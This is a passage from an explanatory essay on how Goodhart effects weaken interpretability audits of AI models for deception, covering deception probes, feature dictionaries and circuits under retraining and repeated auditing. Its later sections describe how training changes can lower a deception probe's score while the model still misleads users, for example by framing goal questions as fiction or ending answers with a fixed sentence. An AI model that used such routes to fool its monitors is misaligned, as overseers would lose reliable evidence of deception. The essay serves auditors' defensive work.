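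A method that gives better scores may also be less thorough. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get by swapping activations between paired prompts. But both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so this method missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. By contrast, three kinds of ablation gave the same result in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). Auditors can run several methods to find out whether a circuit finding depends on the method.

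### Fresh models and repeated audits

If resampling produces a fresh model for each audit, a pass still has the likelihood ratio of 9 from the earlier example, no matter how many models failed first.

A pass is much weaker evidence if the developer audits one model repeatedly and reports only the pass. A misaligned model fails each audit with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, it fails ten audits in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent of misaligned models pass at least once, as do practically all aligned models. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 instead of 9. From a base rate of 10 per cent, the reported pass raises the probability of alignment to about 15 per cent instead of 50.

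The same effect appears when M = G + noise. With a noise variance of 1, the best of ten independent audits of the same model scores on average 1.54 higher than a single audit. The expected G doesn't rise, because all ten audits measure the same model.

How much harm this does depends on how independent the errors are. If auditors run the same probe on the same saved answers, they get the same result every time, and the ratio stays at 9. New prompts, newly sampled answers, a refitted probe and a new dictionary each change part of the error, so in practice the ratio would probably fall between 9 and 1.5.

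Repeated audits are valuable if the auditors keep all the results. If the audits' errors are independent, a misaligned model is about 43 million times as likely as an aligned one to fail nine audits and then pass the tenth. Anyone who saw the whole record would conclude that the model was misaligned, but someone who heard only about the pass would consider it weak evidence of alignment. Averaging the ten scores would reduce the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 and raise the shrinkage factor from 0.5 to 0.91.

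Retraining doesn't always produce a fresh model in this sense. Suppose a developer repeats only the last, short stage of training with a different random seed, and the unwanted property comes from an earlier stage. G will hardly change, but the auditors will fit a new probe and so get a new measurement error. Ten rounds of this are much closer to ten audits of one model than to audits of ten independent models, though the developer can truthfully report that each audit examined a different model.

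### Reusing the same audit prompts

So far, the noise in each audit has not depended on earlier results. But if a developer revises a recipe after every audit and the auditors keep using the same prompts, the developer may gradually fit the recipe to those prompts. Researchers in adaptive data analysis study the general problem of how reliable a dataset remains when earlier answers from it determine the next question.

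Suppose the audit score is the share of 1,000 fixed prompts on which a probe raises an alarm. The prompts are a sample from the much larger set of situations that the auditors care about. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) states a standard bound for machine-learning competitions that also applies here if the developer chooses all k models before seeing any scores. The probability that any of the k measured rates differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of prompts. With 95 per cent confidence, the measured rate for one model is within 4.3 percentage points of its true value, and the rates for 100 models are all within 6.4 points. Testing many models chosen in advance therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

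This bound no longer holds if the developer uses each score to decide what to try next. If the developer tests 100 small changes to the training data that have no real effect on deception, about half will happen to lower the alarm rate slightly on these 1,000 prompts. If the developer combines those changes and their accidental gains add up, the final model will score much better on the audit prompts but no better on new ones. Blum and Hardt show that on an ordinary competition leaderboard, this kind of error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

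Their alternative, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a participant can receive, and therefore how much they can learn about the test set. The error of the best reported score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which increases very slowly with k.

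Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout data. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

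These results describe the worst case. When Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the ordinary leaderboard was about as accurate as their own. Developers who revise a recipe a few times for sensible reasons may also overfit a prompt set only slightly.

Auditors can still borrow the main precautions by counting how often the developer has received results from a prompt set, reporting only clear improvements, and replacing the set after a fixed number of uses. The guarantees would no longer hold if auditors reported in detail which prompts raised alarms, and they cover only new prompts of the same kind. If a probe misses a certain type of lie on every prompt, replacing the prompts will not expose the problem.

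### When a few errors are very large

The shrinkage formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one is extreme rather than because both are fairly large.

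Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selection can stop working when the error is independent of G and has a sufficiently heavier tail than G. As the threshold on M rises, the expected G of the cases above it eventually falls back to the average for all cases. If the error instead has a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and G has no upper limit, the expected G keeps rising. In an audit it would level off at some point, because a model can't be more than completely free of an unwanted property.

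A few bad measurements can produce this effect. Suppose the variances are 1, as before, except that one audit in a hundred goes badly wrong and has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold on M | Expected G of a passing model, ordinary noise | Expected G if 1 per cent of audits go badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.13 |

A stricter threshold gives better models when audits have only ordinary noise, but worse models when an audit occasionally goes wrong, because a growing share of passes then come from the bad audits. At a threshold of 6, nearly all passes do. This error distribution isn't technically heavy-tailed, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed one over this range.

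Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about reward models, but errors in audit signals could behave differently. A dictionary that lacks the relevant feature, or a circuit whose accuracy falls to zero under another kind of ablation, looks more like an occasional complete failure than ordinary noise. Kwa and colleagues also warn that their results on selection assume the error is independent of G, which seems false in practice.

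If auditors suspect such failures, they should be wary of choosing the model with the best score. A moderate threshold is safer, and an unusually clean result is a reason to check whether the audit worked.

### Estimating the discount

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, regressional Goodhart causes mild decay. As the developer compares more models, the winner's expected G keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It stays a fixed fraction of the winner's score, with both measured from the average. Auditors can therefore correct the score by multiplying its distance from the average by the shrinkage factor.

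Auditors can estimate the shrinkage factor by measuring every candidate twice, with new prompts and a newly fitted probe or dictionary the second time. If the errors in the two audits are independent and equally large, the scores share only G, and their correlation equals the shrinkage factor. If the correlation is 0.5 and the best of ten models scored 2.18 in the first audit, that model should score about 1.09 on average in the second. A much larger drop, repeated across several comparisons, would suggest that the errors are heavy-tailed or that the recipe has been overfitted to the first prompts.

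The estimate needs more models than many developers can afford to train. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.86. Repeating the audit also can't reveal errors that both audits share, such as a kind of lie that both probes miss. Shared errors make the correlation too high and the calculated discount too small.

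## Moving beyond the conditions where the signal was tested (extremal Goodhart)

The correction for noise assumes that an audit signal works equally well on every candidate model. That assumption can fail after retraining, because auditors validate a probe, a feature dictionary or a circuit on particular models and prompts, and the retrained model may produce activations unlike any in those tests. This is extremal Goodhart, and it can happen even if nobody is trying to change the signal.

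### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, the same relationship between the measure M and the goal G holds everywhere, but the auditors have learned a simplified version that is accurate only near the cases they observed. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.1M², and the auditors have tested only models with M between 0 and 1. If they assume that G equals M, their error is at most 0.1 in that range. But at M = 5 they would predict G = 5, while the true value is 2.5, and at M = 10 the true value is zero.

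In a change of regime, the relationship between the metric M and the goal G changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x up to a boundary and G = M + y beyond it. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly on ordinary days but reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how its readings relate to damage would underestimate the damage from a storm.

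More data from the old conditions reduces noise but doesn't solve either of these problems. It mostly makes the auditors more confident in a relationship that no longer holds. A very large sample might reveal the slight curve in the M² example if the auditors looked for one, but no number of readings on ordinary days would show how the instrument behaves in a storm.

A probe or feature dictionary fitted on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is subject to a change of regime, because a different network now produces the activations. If the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations less well, auditors who rely on it will miss more of what the model represents. A circuit established on a narrow set of prompts is usually a case of model insufficiency, since the description may be correct for those prompts but incomplete for others. A score cleaner than that of any model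 known to be honest could be a case of either problem, because nobody has checked what such a score means.

### An example of a shifted probe

Suppose a deception probe's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for honest answers and mean 3 for deceptive ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The auditors set the alarm threshold at 1.5. About 93 per cent of honest answers and about 7 per cent of deceptive ones pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favour of honesty.

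The developer then retrains the model, and the new model represents deception differently. Honest answers still score 0 on average, but deceptive answers now average 1. The old probe passes 69 per cent of deceptive answers, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.35, even though nobody was trying to defeat the probe. The table shows how the ratio changes as the deceptive mean moves. The last column treats the pass rates for answers as pass rates for whole models and assumes a base rate of 10 per cent.

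| Mean score of deceptive answers | Deceptive answers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 14 | 61% |
| 2 | 31% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 69% | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0 | 93% | 1 | 10% |

Most of the drop in the ratio happens early, with almost four fifths of its value lost by the time the mean has moved from 3 to 2. Auditors who look only at the scores for honest answers would not notice the drop, because those scores have not changed.

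Now suppose that retraining lowers every score by 2, so that honest answers average −2 and deceptive ones 1. At the old threshold, 69 per cent of deceptive answers again pass, and the ratio is about 1.4. But the probe still separates honest from deceptive answers as well as before, so moving the threshold to −0.5 restores the ratio of 14. If only the deceptive scores have moved, changing the threshold doesn't help much. At 0.5, halfway between the means, the ratio is only 2.2.

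The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, distinguishes the two situations. It falls from 98 to 76 per cent if only the deceptive scores move and stays at 98 if all scores move together.

### Old probes on updated models

Recent studies have found both losses of separation and shifts that mainly affect the threshold. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four properties to two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of tests. It fell by at least that much in 43 per cent of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54 per cent after QLoRA, which applies the same method to a quantised model.

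How often a drop of this size occurred also depended on the property being probed. Across all the updates, it occurred in 57 per cent of tests of probes for private data, but in only 8 per cent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. The second figure is surprisingly low because some of the updates trained the models on refusing unsafe requests. Retraining a behaviour therefore does not always spoil the probe for it.

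Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss in probe performance. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning models had been fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with another model, DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. One likely reason is that a linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction, and part of the rotation was probably in other directions.

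These results conflict less than they seem. Tsatsos fitted his probes to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that Duan also used for the most stable of the four properties. But prompts alone don't explain the difference. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes tested on XSTest lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after a 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

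The old threshold can also stop working while the AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

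The test in which false alarms fell is the most worrying for auditors. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from about 3.8 to 1.6. False alarms dropped to roughly one eighteenth of their earlier rate, so the updated model would have looked unusually clean on harmless prompts too. An auditor who sees a drop like this should suspect that the probe has weakened before concluding that the model has improved.

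In most of the other tests, scores drifted upwards, which would make a retrained model more likely to fail its audit. But a developer who keeps revising until a model passes is selecting for downward drift, so it could be more common among passing models than among retrained models in general.

### New kinds of input

Tsatsos also tested his probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Changing the prompts lowered the AUROC far more than changing the model did. On the base models, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. Moving the same probes to the successor models changed the OR-Bench figures by between −0.015 and +0.053.

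Thresholds carried over even less well. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An auditor who validated the probe only on XSTest could have estimated the 90 per cent more precisely by adding more prompts of the same kind, but would have had no warning of the drop.

Some probes do transfer well. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on general-knowledge questions to predict which multiple-choice answer a model would give, then tested them on difficult science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe was 67.8 per cent accurate both with and without further training on the science questions. However, the further training used only 19 questions. Both sets also offered four possible answers, so this is an easier change than a new kind of deception.

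Retraining can change both the model and the text it processes, even if the auditors keep the same prompts. A deception probe often reads activations from the model's own answer, and a retrained model may write longer answers, use a different style or tell a different kind of lie. Some of the activations then come from kinds of text on which the probe was not tested.

### Feature dictionaries and circuits

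A sparse autoencoder can fail on a retrained model even when the activations seem to have changed very little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was at least 0.96 at every layer measured. But when he passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder made for the original model, the similarity of the resulting feature activations fell as low as 0.557 after training on logical inference, and to 0.707 after training on harmful requests.

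A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28 per cent as long as the new activation itself. Features in these dictionaries switch on only above a threshold, so even a modest change can turn many of them on or off. Chopra's result doesn't show that the features' descriptions have become wrong, since some of the changes may reflect what the model learned.

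A more direct test is how well a dictionary reconstructs the new activations. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who used dictionaries from base models on the corresponding chat models. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 per cent for a dictionary trained on the chat model. On the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Tsatsos also reports that Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction was typically 7 to 8 per cent worse across three other model families, and that old features remained relevant but were active in different patterns.

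A good overall reconstruction might still miss a change in one rare feature. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. Such a change would barely affect an average over thousands of features, even if it included the feature the auditor was watching.

Separately trained dictionaries often contain different features, so training a new one for each model isn't a simple solution. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one dictionary on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints. Auditors could do the same with every candidate model, though they would have to retrain the dictionary after each revision.

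Researchers have run fewer direct tests on circuits. Tsatsos cites work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that the components a model uses to track which object has which property kept the same role after fine-tuning. He also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the training method, with some methods producing a distinct mechanism. An auditor who looks for the old refusal circuit in a model trained by another method may therefore be looking for a mechanism that the model doesn't use. A circuit found with one sentence template may also not be the one the model uses for another.

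### Distance from the starting model

Research on reward models has shown how a measure can fail as a model moves away from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model for a smaller reward model's score (the proxy reward) and tracked the large reward model's score (the true reward).

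They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n selection), the true reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). In both cases, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β). Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can cause a similar fall even if the proxy works equally well everywhere.

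The formula for best-of-n selection also shows why picking from a fixed set of candidates is fairly safe from extremal Goodhart. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives a distance of 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Using a hundred times as many candidates therefore only about doubles the distance. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because it can train a model to frequently give answers that the starting model would almost never give.

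These curves suggest that an audit signal should become less reliable as retraining moves the model further. The newer studies only partly support this, because a model can move a long way without affecting a particular probe. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the loss of AUROC. Shire and Kim compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B using a standard measure of similarity between activations. Similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms more than tripled.

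Movement along the probe's direction seems to matter much more than the total distance activations move. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on general instructions for 25 steps and, separately, on safety data for 400 steps. The general training moved the average activation for harmless prompts slightly further (28.9 against 25.1 in standardised units), but the safety training moved it roughly 30 times as far along the probe's direction. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged rose by 19 percentage points after the safety training and by 4 after the general training. Developers are likely to add safety data after a failed audit, so their revisions may disturb a safety probe more than most other training does.

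The number of training steps is also a poor measure of distance. The same safety data moved the activations about twice as far after 25 steps as after 400. Du and colleagues found that about 86 per cent of the increase in feature activations during reinforcement learning on mathematics happened in the first 50 steps.

### Revalidating and refitting the signal

The discount for noise grows as the developer compares more models, but in extremal Goodhart the evidence weakens mainly with how far retraining has moved the model in the directions that affect the signal. A probe may stay nearly as reliable across 20 models that differ only in the random seed of a short final training stage, while a single change to the safety data could make it unreliable. The decline can also be sudden. In small-scale experiments in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of unchanged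 probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training.

Auditors can start by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and comparing the scores with the old ones, which takes little effort. Shire and Kim used this check to estimate the new false-alarm rate. Their estimate flagged 92 per cent of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC caught only 2 per cent of the damaged cases. When they reset the threshold using the stored prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to its target. But this check would miss the shift in the worked example, where only the scores for deceptive cases changed.

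To detect that kind of shift, auditors need labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers from the new model. They can fit a new probe on some of them and test both probes on the rest. If the new probe works much better than the old one, the old probe's clean result is weak evidence.

Refitting often succeeds. Duan's refitted probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that classify statements as true or false made fewer errors on later versions of the OLMo 3 models than on the base models, however many labelled examples the researchers used.

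Realignment is an easier alternative that needs no labels. Researchers run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a mathematical map from the new model's activations to the old model's, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan found that this repaired all 111 damaged probes he tested, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one common type of map preserved the AUROC but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 cases. Auditors who use realignment therefore still have to check the probe's threshold.

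Refitting fails if a linear probe can no longer find the information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so almost half the loss remained after refitting. Dingeto produced a clearer case by training a model to bring its activations closer to reconstructions made from written descriptions of them. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, though the model predicted text as well as before. A low score from a refitted deception probe is reassuring only if the probe can still catch known examples of deception in the new model.

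Those examples may be the hardest part to get. A retrained model may refuse to lie on instruction, and probes that catch instructed lies often miss the hidden behaviours auditors care about. Researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of the new model, but this takes further training, which changes the activations again. If they reuse the old labelled examples instead, the new probe will fit the new model but may miss the same behaviours the old one did.

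## Changing the signal without changing its cause (causal Goodhart)

Causal Goodhart can occur when a developer changes the training recipe after a failed audit, but not when it only chooses between finished models. Whether a cleaner signal means a better model depends on whether the change affected the signal's cause or only the signal.

### From disposition to signal

Suppose a model has a disposition to deceive users about its goals. When a user asks about them, the disposition changes the model's activations, perhaps by making the model represent its answer as false. A probe converts this representation into a score, which is the audit signal. The disposition also produces the false answer, by a separate path that may not pass through the representation.

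Removing the disposition changes both the signal and the behaviour, but changing the representation, or what the probe picks up from it, may change only the signal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where someone can intervene, and changing the training recipe can affect any of them.

In the first case, the measure M and the goal G share a cause. Their example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which two tests that used to agree become less closely related. In an audit, one dataset of sales conversations might have both taught the model to deceive and produced the representation that the probe detects. Dropping the dataset then removes a real cause of the deception, but it also makes the probe less useful. If M and G each equal the shared cause plus independent noise, and all three variances are 1, their correlation is 0.5. Once the developer fixes the shared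 cause at one value, the correlation falls to zero, and the probe can no longer show which later models deceive for some other reason.

The developer can also intervene on a link in the chain between G and M. For example, the developer could add training data that presents questions about the model's goals as exercises in fiction. The model might then represent its answers as fiction instead of falsehood, which would lower the probe's score even if the model misled users as often as before.

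In metric manipulation, the developer changes M and nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades. Suppose the probe reads the last token of each answer, and the developer adds training examples that all end with the same polite sentence. The last token may then carry little information about whether the answer was honest, even if the developer only meant to make the model more polite.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when no one is mistaken about how the signal works. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone with an accurate model of wind speeds can make that model inaccurate by building many windmills, which slow the wind. Similarly, a probe can be accurate on every existing model and become inaccurate because of what the developer does next.

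### Decoding a property and using it

A car's fuel gauge predicts how far the car will go, but moving the needle doesn't add fuel. Similarly, researchers can decode a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property to produce its output.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also ablate the direction and see whether the behaviour weakens. Both tests need a comparison with a random direction, because any large disturbance can affect the output.

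In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, an unreviewed student report from a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) describe a probe that failed the steering test. They trained a very small language model to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the equation would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then steered the model along the probe's direction on 97 partly completed answers. At the three strengths they tried, accuracy ranged from 7 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than with a random direction, which is within the range expected from chance.

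Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers to each problem still raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. A signal can therefore be informative without helping to produce the behaviour, as long as nobody tries to improve the behaviour by changing the signal.

The steering result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. A test on 97 answers could easily miss an effect of several points. Yeung and Ramaswamy think the model spreads information about correctness over many dimensions, so a single direction captures only part of it. And making a model represent its answer as correct would not necessarily improve its arithmetic.

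Other directions pass the test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Three ordinary chat models showed these traits in 4 to 34 per cent of cases. Subtracting the matching vector during generation brought the rate below 6 per cent for both traits in every model. The answers remained coherent except in one case, where the coherence score fell to 40 per cent. These directions can clearly affect behaviour, but the results don't show that the traits act only through them.

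Feature descriptions need the same kind of test. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) labelled directions, which were single neurons and similar units rather than sparse-autoencoder features, by the words each one promotes or suppresses in the output. It selected directions related to truth or falsehood in four models and measured how much each one contributed when the model judged a statement true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect. Some of the other directions had clear labels but no effect, and some pushed against the model's verdict. If a "falsehood" feature becomes inactive after retraining, it may never have contributed to the model's lies in the first place.

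### When other components compensate

Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the part that researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word with how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. Without compensation, the score should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

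In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating the attention part of layer 18, which moves information between tokens, made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage it to learn backups.

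Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the smaller units within an attention layer, and found that the rest of the model compensated, across several model families and sizes. The compensation usually restored only part of the lost effect, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

Compensation by other components can hide most of a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". The correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the other name. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or about 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensate.

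Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in measurements of the intact model. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 94 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But researchers must already know the main heads. When Gong's group removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, the AUROC fell to 40 per cent, no better than guessing.

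Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate are already active and opposing the main component, rather than dormant backups that switch on. When researchers remove the main component's signal, this opposition also shrinks, so the behaviour partly survives.

To test this, they varied the signal in the main neurons gradually instead of deleting it. They set its strength λ to 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal was absent and −1 when it was reversed. A backup that switches on should show no change until λ falls past some point. Instead, the contribution E of most directions was close to a straight line:

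E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because they had clear labels, so the proportion may not hold for other parts of a model. They also found counterweights in the GPT-2 small circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

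Both explanations create a similar problem for an auditor. If retraining weakens the component the auditor is watching, other components may keep the behaviour going, possibly ones that looked irrelevant or even helpful before. These experiments ablated parts of finished models without retraining them. Retraining could make compensation more complete, because it can strengthen an alternative pathway as well as expose one.

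### Do circuit findings resist causal Goodhart?

Circuit findings arguably resist causal Goodhart better than probes do. A probe's score depends on a correlation, so a developer can change it by changing almost anything that correlates with the unwanted property. A circuit finding rests on interventions that changed the model's behaviour. If a circuit is the only way for a model to produce an unwanted behaviour, any change to the training recipe that removes the circuit also removes the behaviour. Changing an intermediary is then a repair, because the intermediary lies on the path to the behaviour as well as the path to the signal.

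This argument works well for a failed audit but less well for a clean one. Researchers can intervene on a single circuit to show that it contributes to deception, but its absence from a retrained model is reassuring only if they can rule out other circuits that do the same job. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had found to the GPT-2 small circuit, its incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so part of the explanation was still missing even in this unusually well-studied case.

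A circuit finding is therefore harder to change by accident than a probe score, but the model may still produce the unwanted behaviour through other pathways. Auditors can partly check for these before retraining by ablating the circuit in the model that failed. If the behaviour continues, removing the circuit would not be enough. If it stops, removing the circuit is more promising, though retraining could still create a new circuit that produces the behaviour.

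### Using internals to change what a model learns

Some developers use what they find inside a model to design changes to its training recipe. Two such methods have behavioural results that help separate genuine repairs from cosmetic ones.

Preventative steering uses a persona vector during training. Researchers first calculate the vector e by comparing the model's average activations when a system prompt tells it to be, for example, evil with its average activations when the prompt tells it to be helpful:

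e = average activations under the "evil" prompt − average activations under the "helpful" prompt

They then add a multiple of e to the model's activations at one layer during fine-tuning, and remove it afterwards. This pushes the model towards the trait they want to avoid, but because the added vector already supplies that trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with and without steering.

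| Training data | General questions: without steering | General questions: with steering | Questions like the training data: without steering | Questions like the training data: with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

On general questions, the rate fell by an average of 96.6 per cent. But the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to coding questions as often as before. Kaczér and colleagues wanted their methods to preserve what the training data taught, since customers may have good reasons to train a model on unusual tasks. An auditor looking for a genuine repair would count this result as a failure, but might miss it by asking only general questions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

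The method also interfered with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on maths problems raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With mild preventative steering, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and with stronger steering it fell to 38 per cent.

Tang and colleagues obtained weaker results with preventative steering when they fine-tuned models on data that directly taught the unwanted trait. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89 and 100 per cent. The strongest steering reduced sycophancy to between 28 and 76 per cent, depending on the model, but left hallucination at 70 per cent or more in all three models.

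Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on the models' refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the share that succeeded fell from 61 to 22 per cent in one model, from 72 to 4 in another and from 91 to 6 in the third. Much of this drop may have been recovery, because the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals earlier. Steering against sycophancy had small effects on refusals, and whether the models appeared safer depended on the benchmark. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

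Preventative steering can therefore reduce bad behaviour, though often only partly. It also makes the persona vector less useful as an audit signal. According to Kaczér and colleagues, training compensates for the added vector by moving the weights away from the trait. Auditors might then get a lower reading along that vector even if the trait survives elsewhere, so they should judge the result by behaviour.

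The second method uses a probe to find the training data responsible for a behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined a flaw that nobody had planted in the open model OLMo 2 7B. During preference training, the model had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Preference training uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt.

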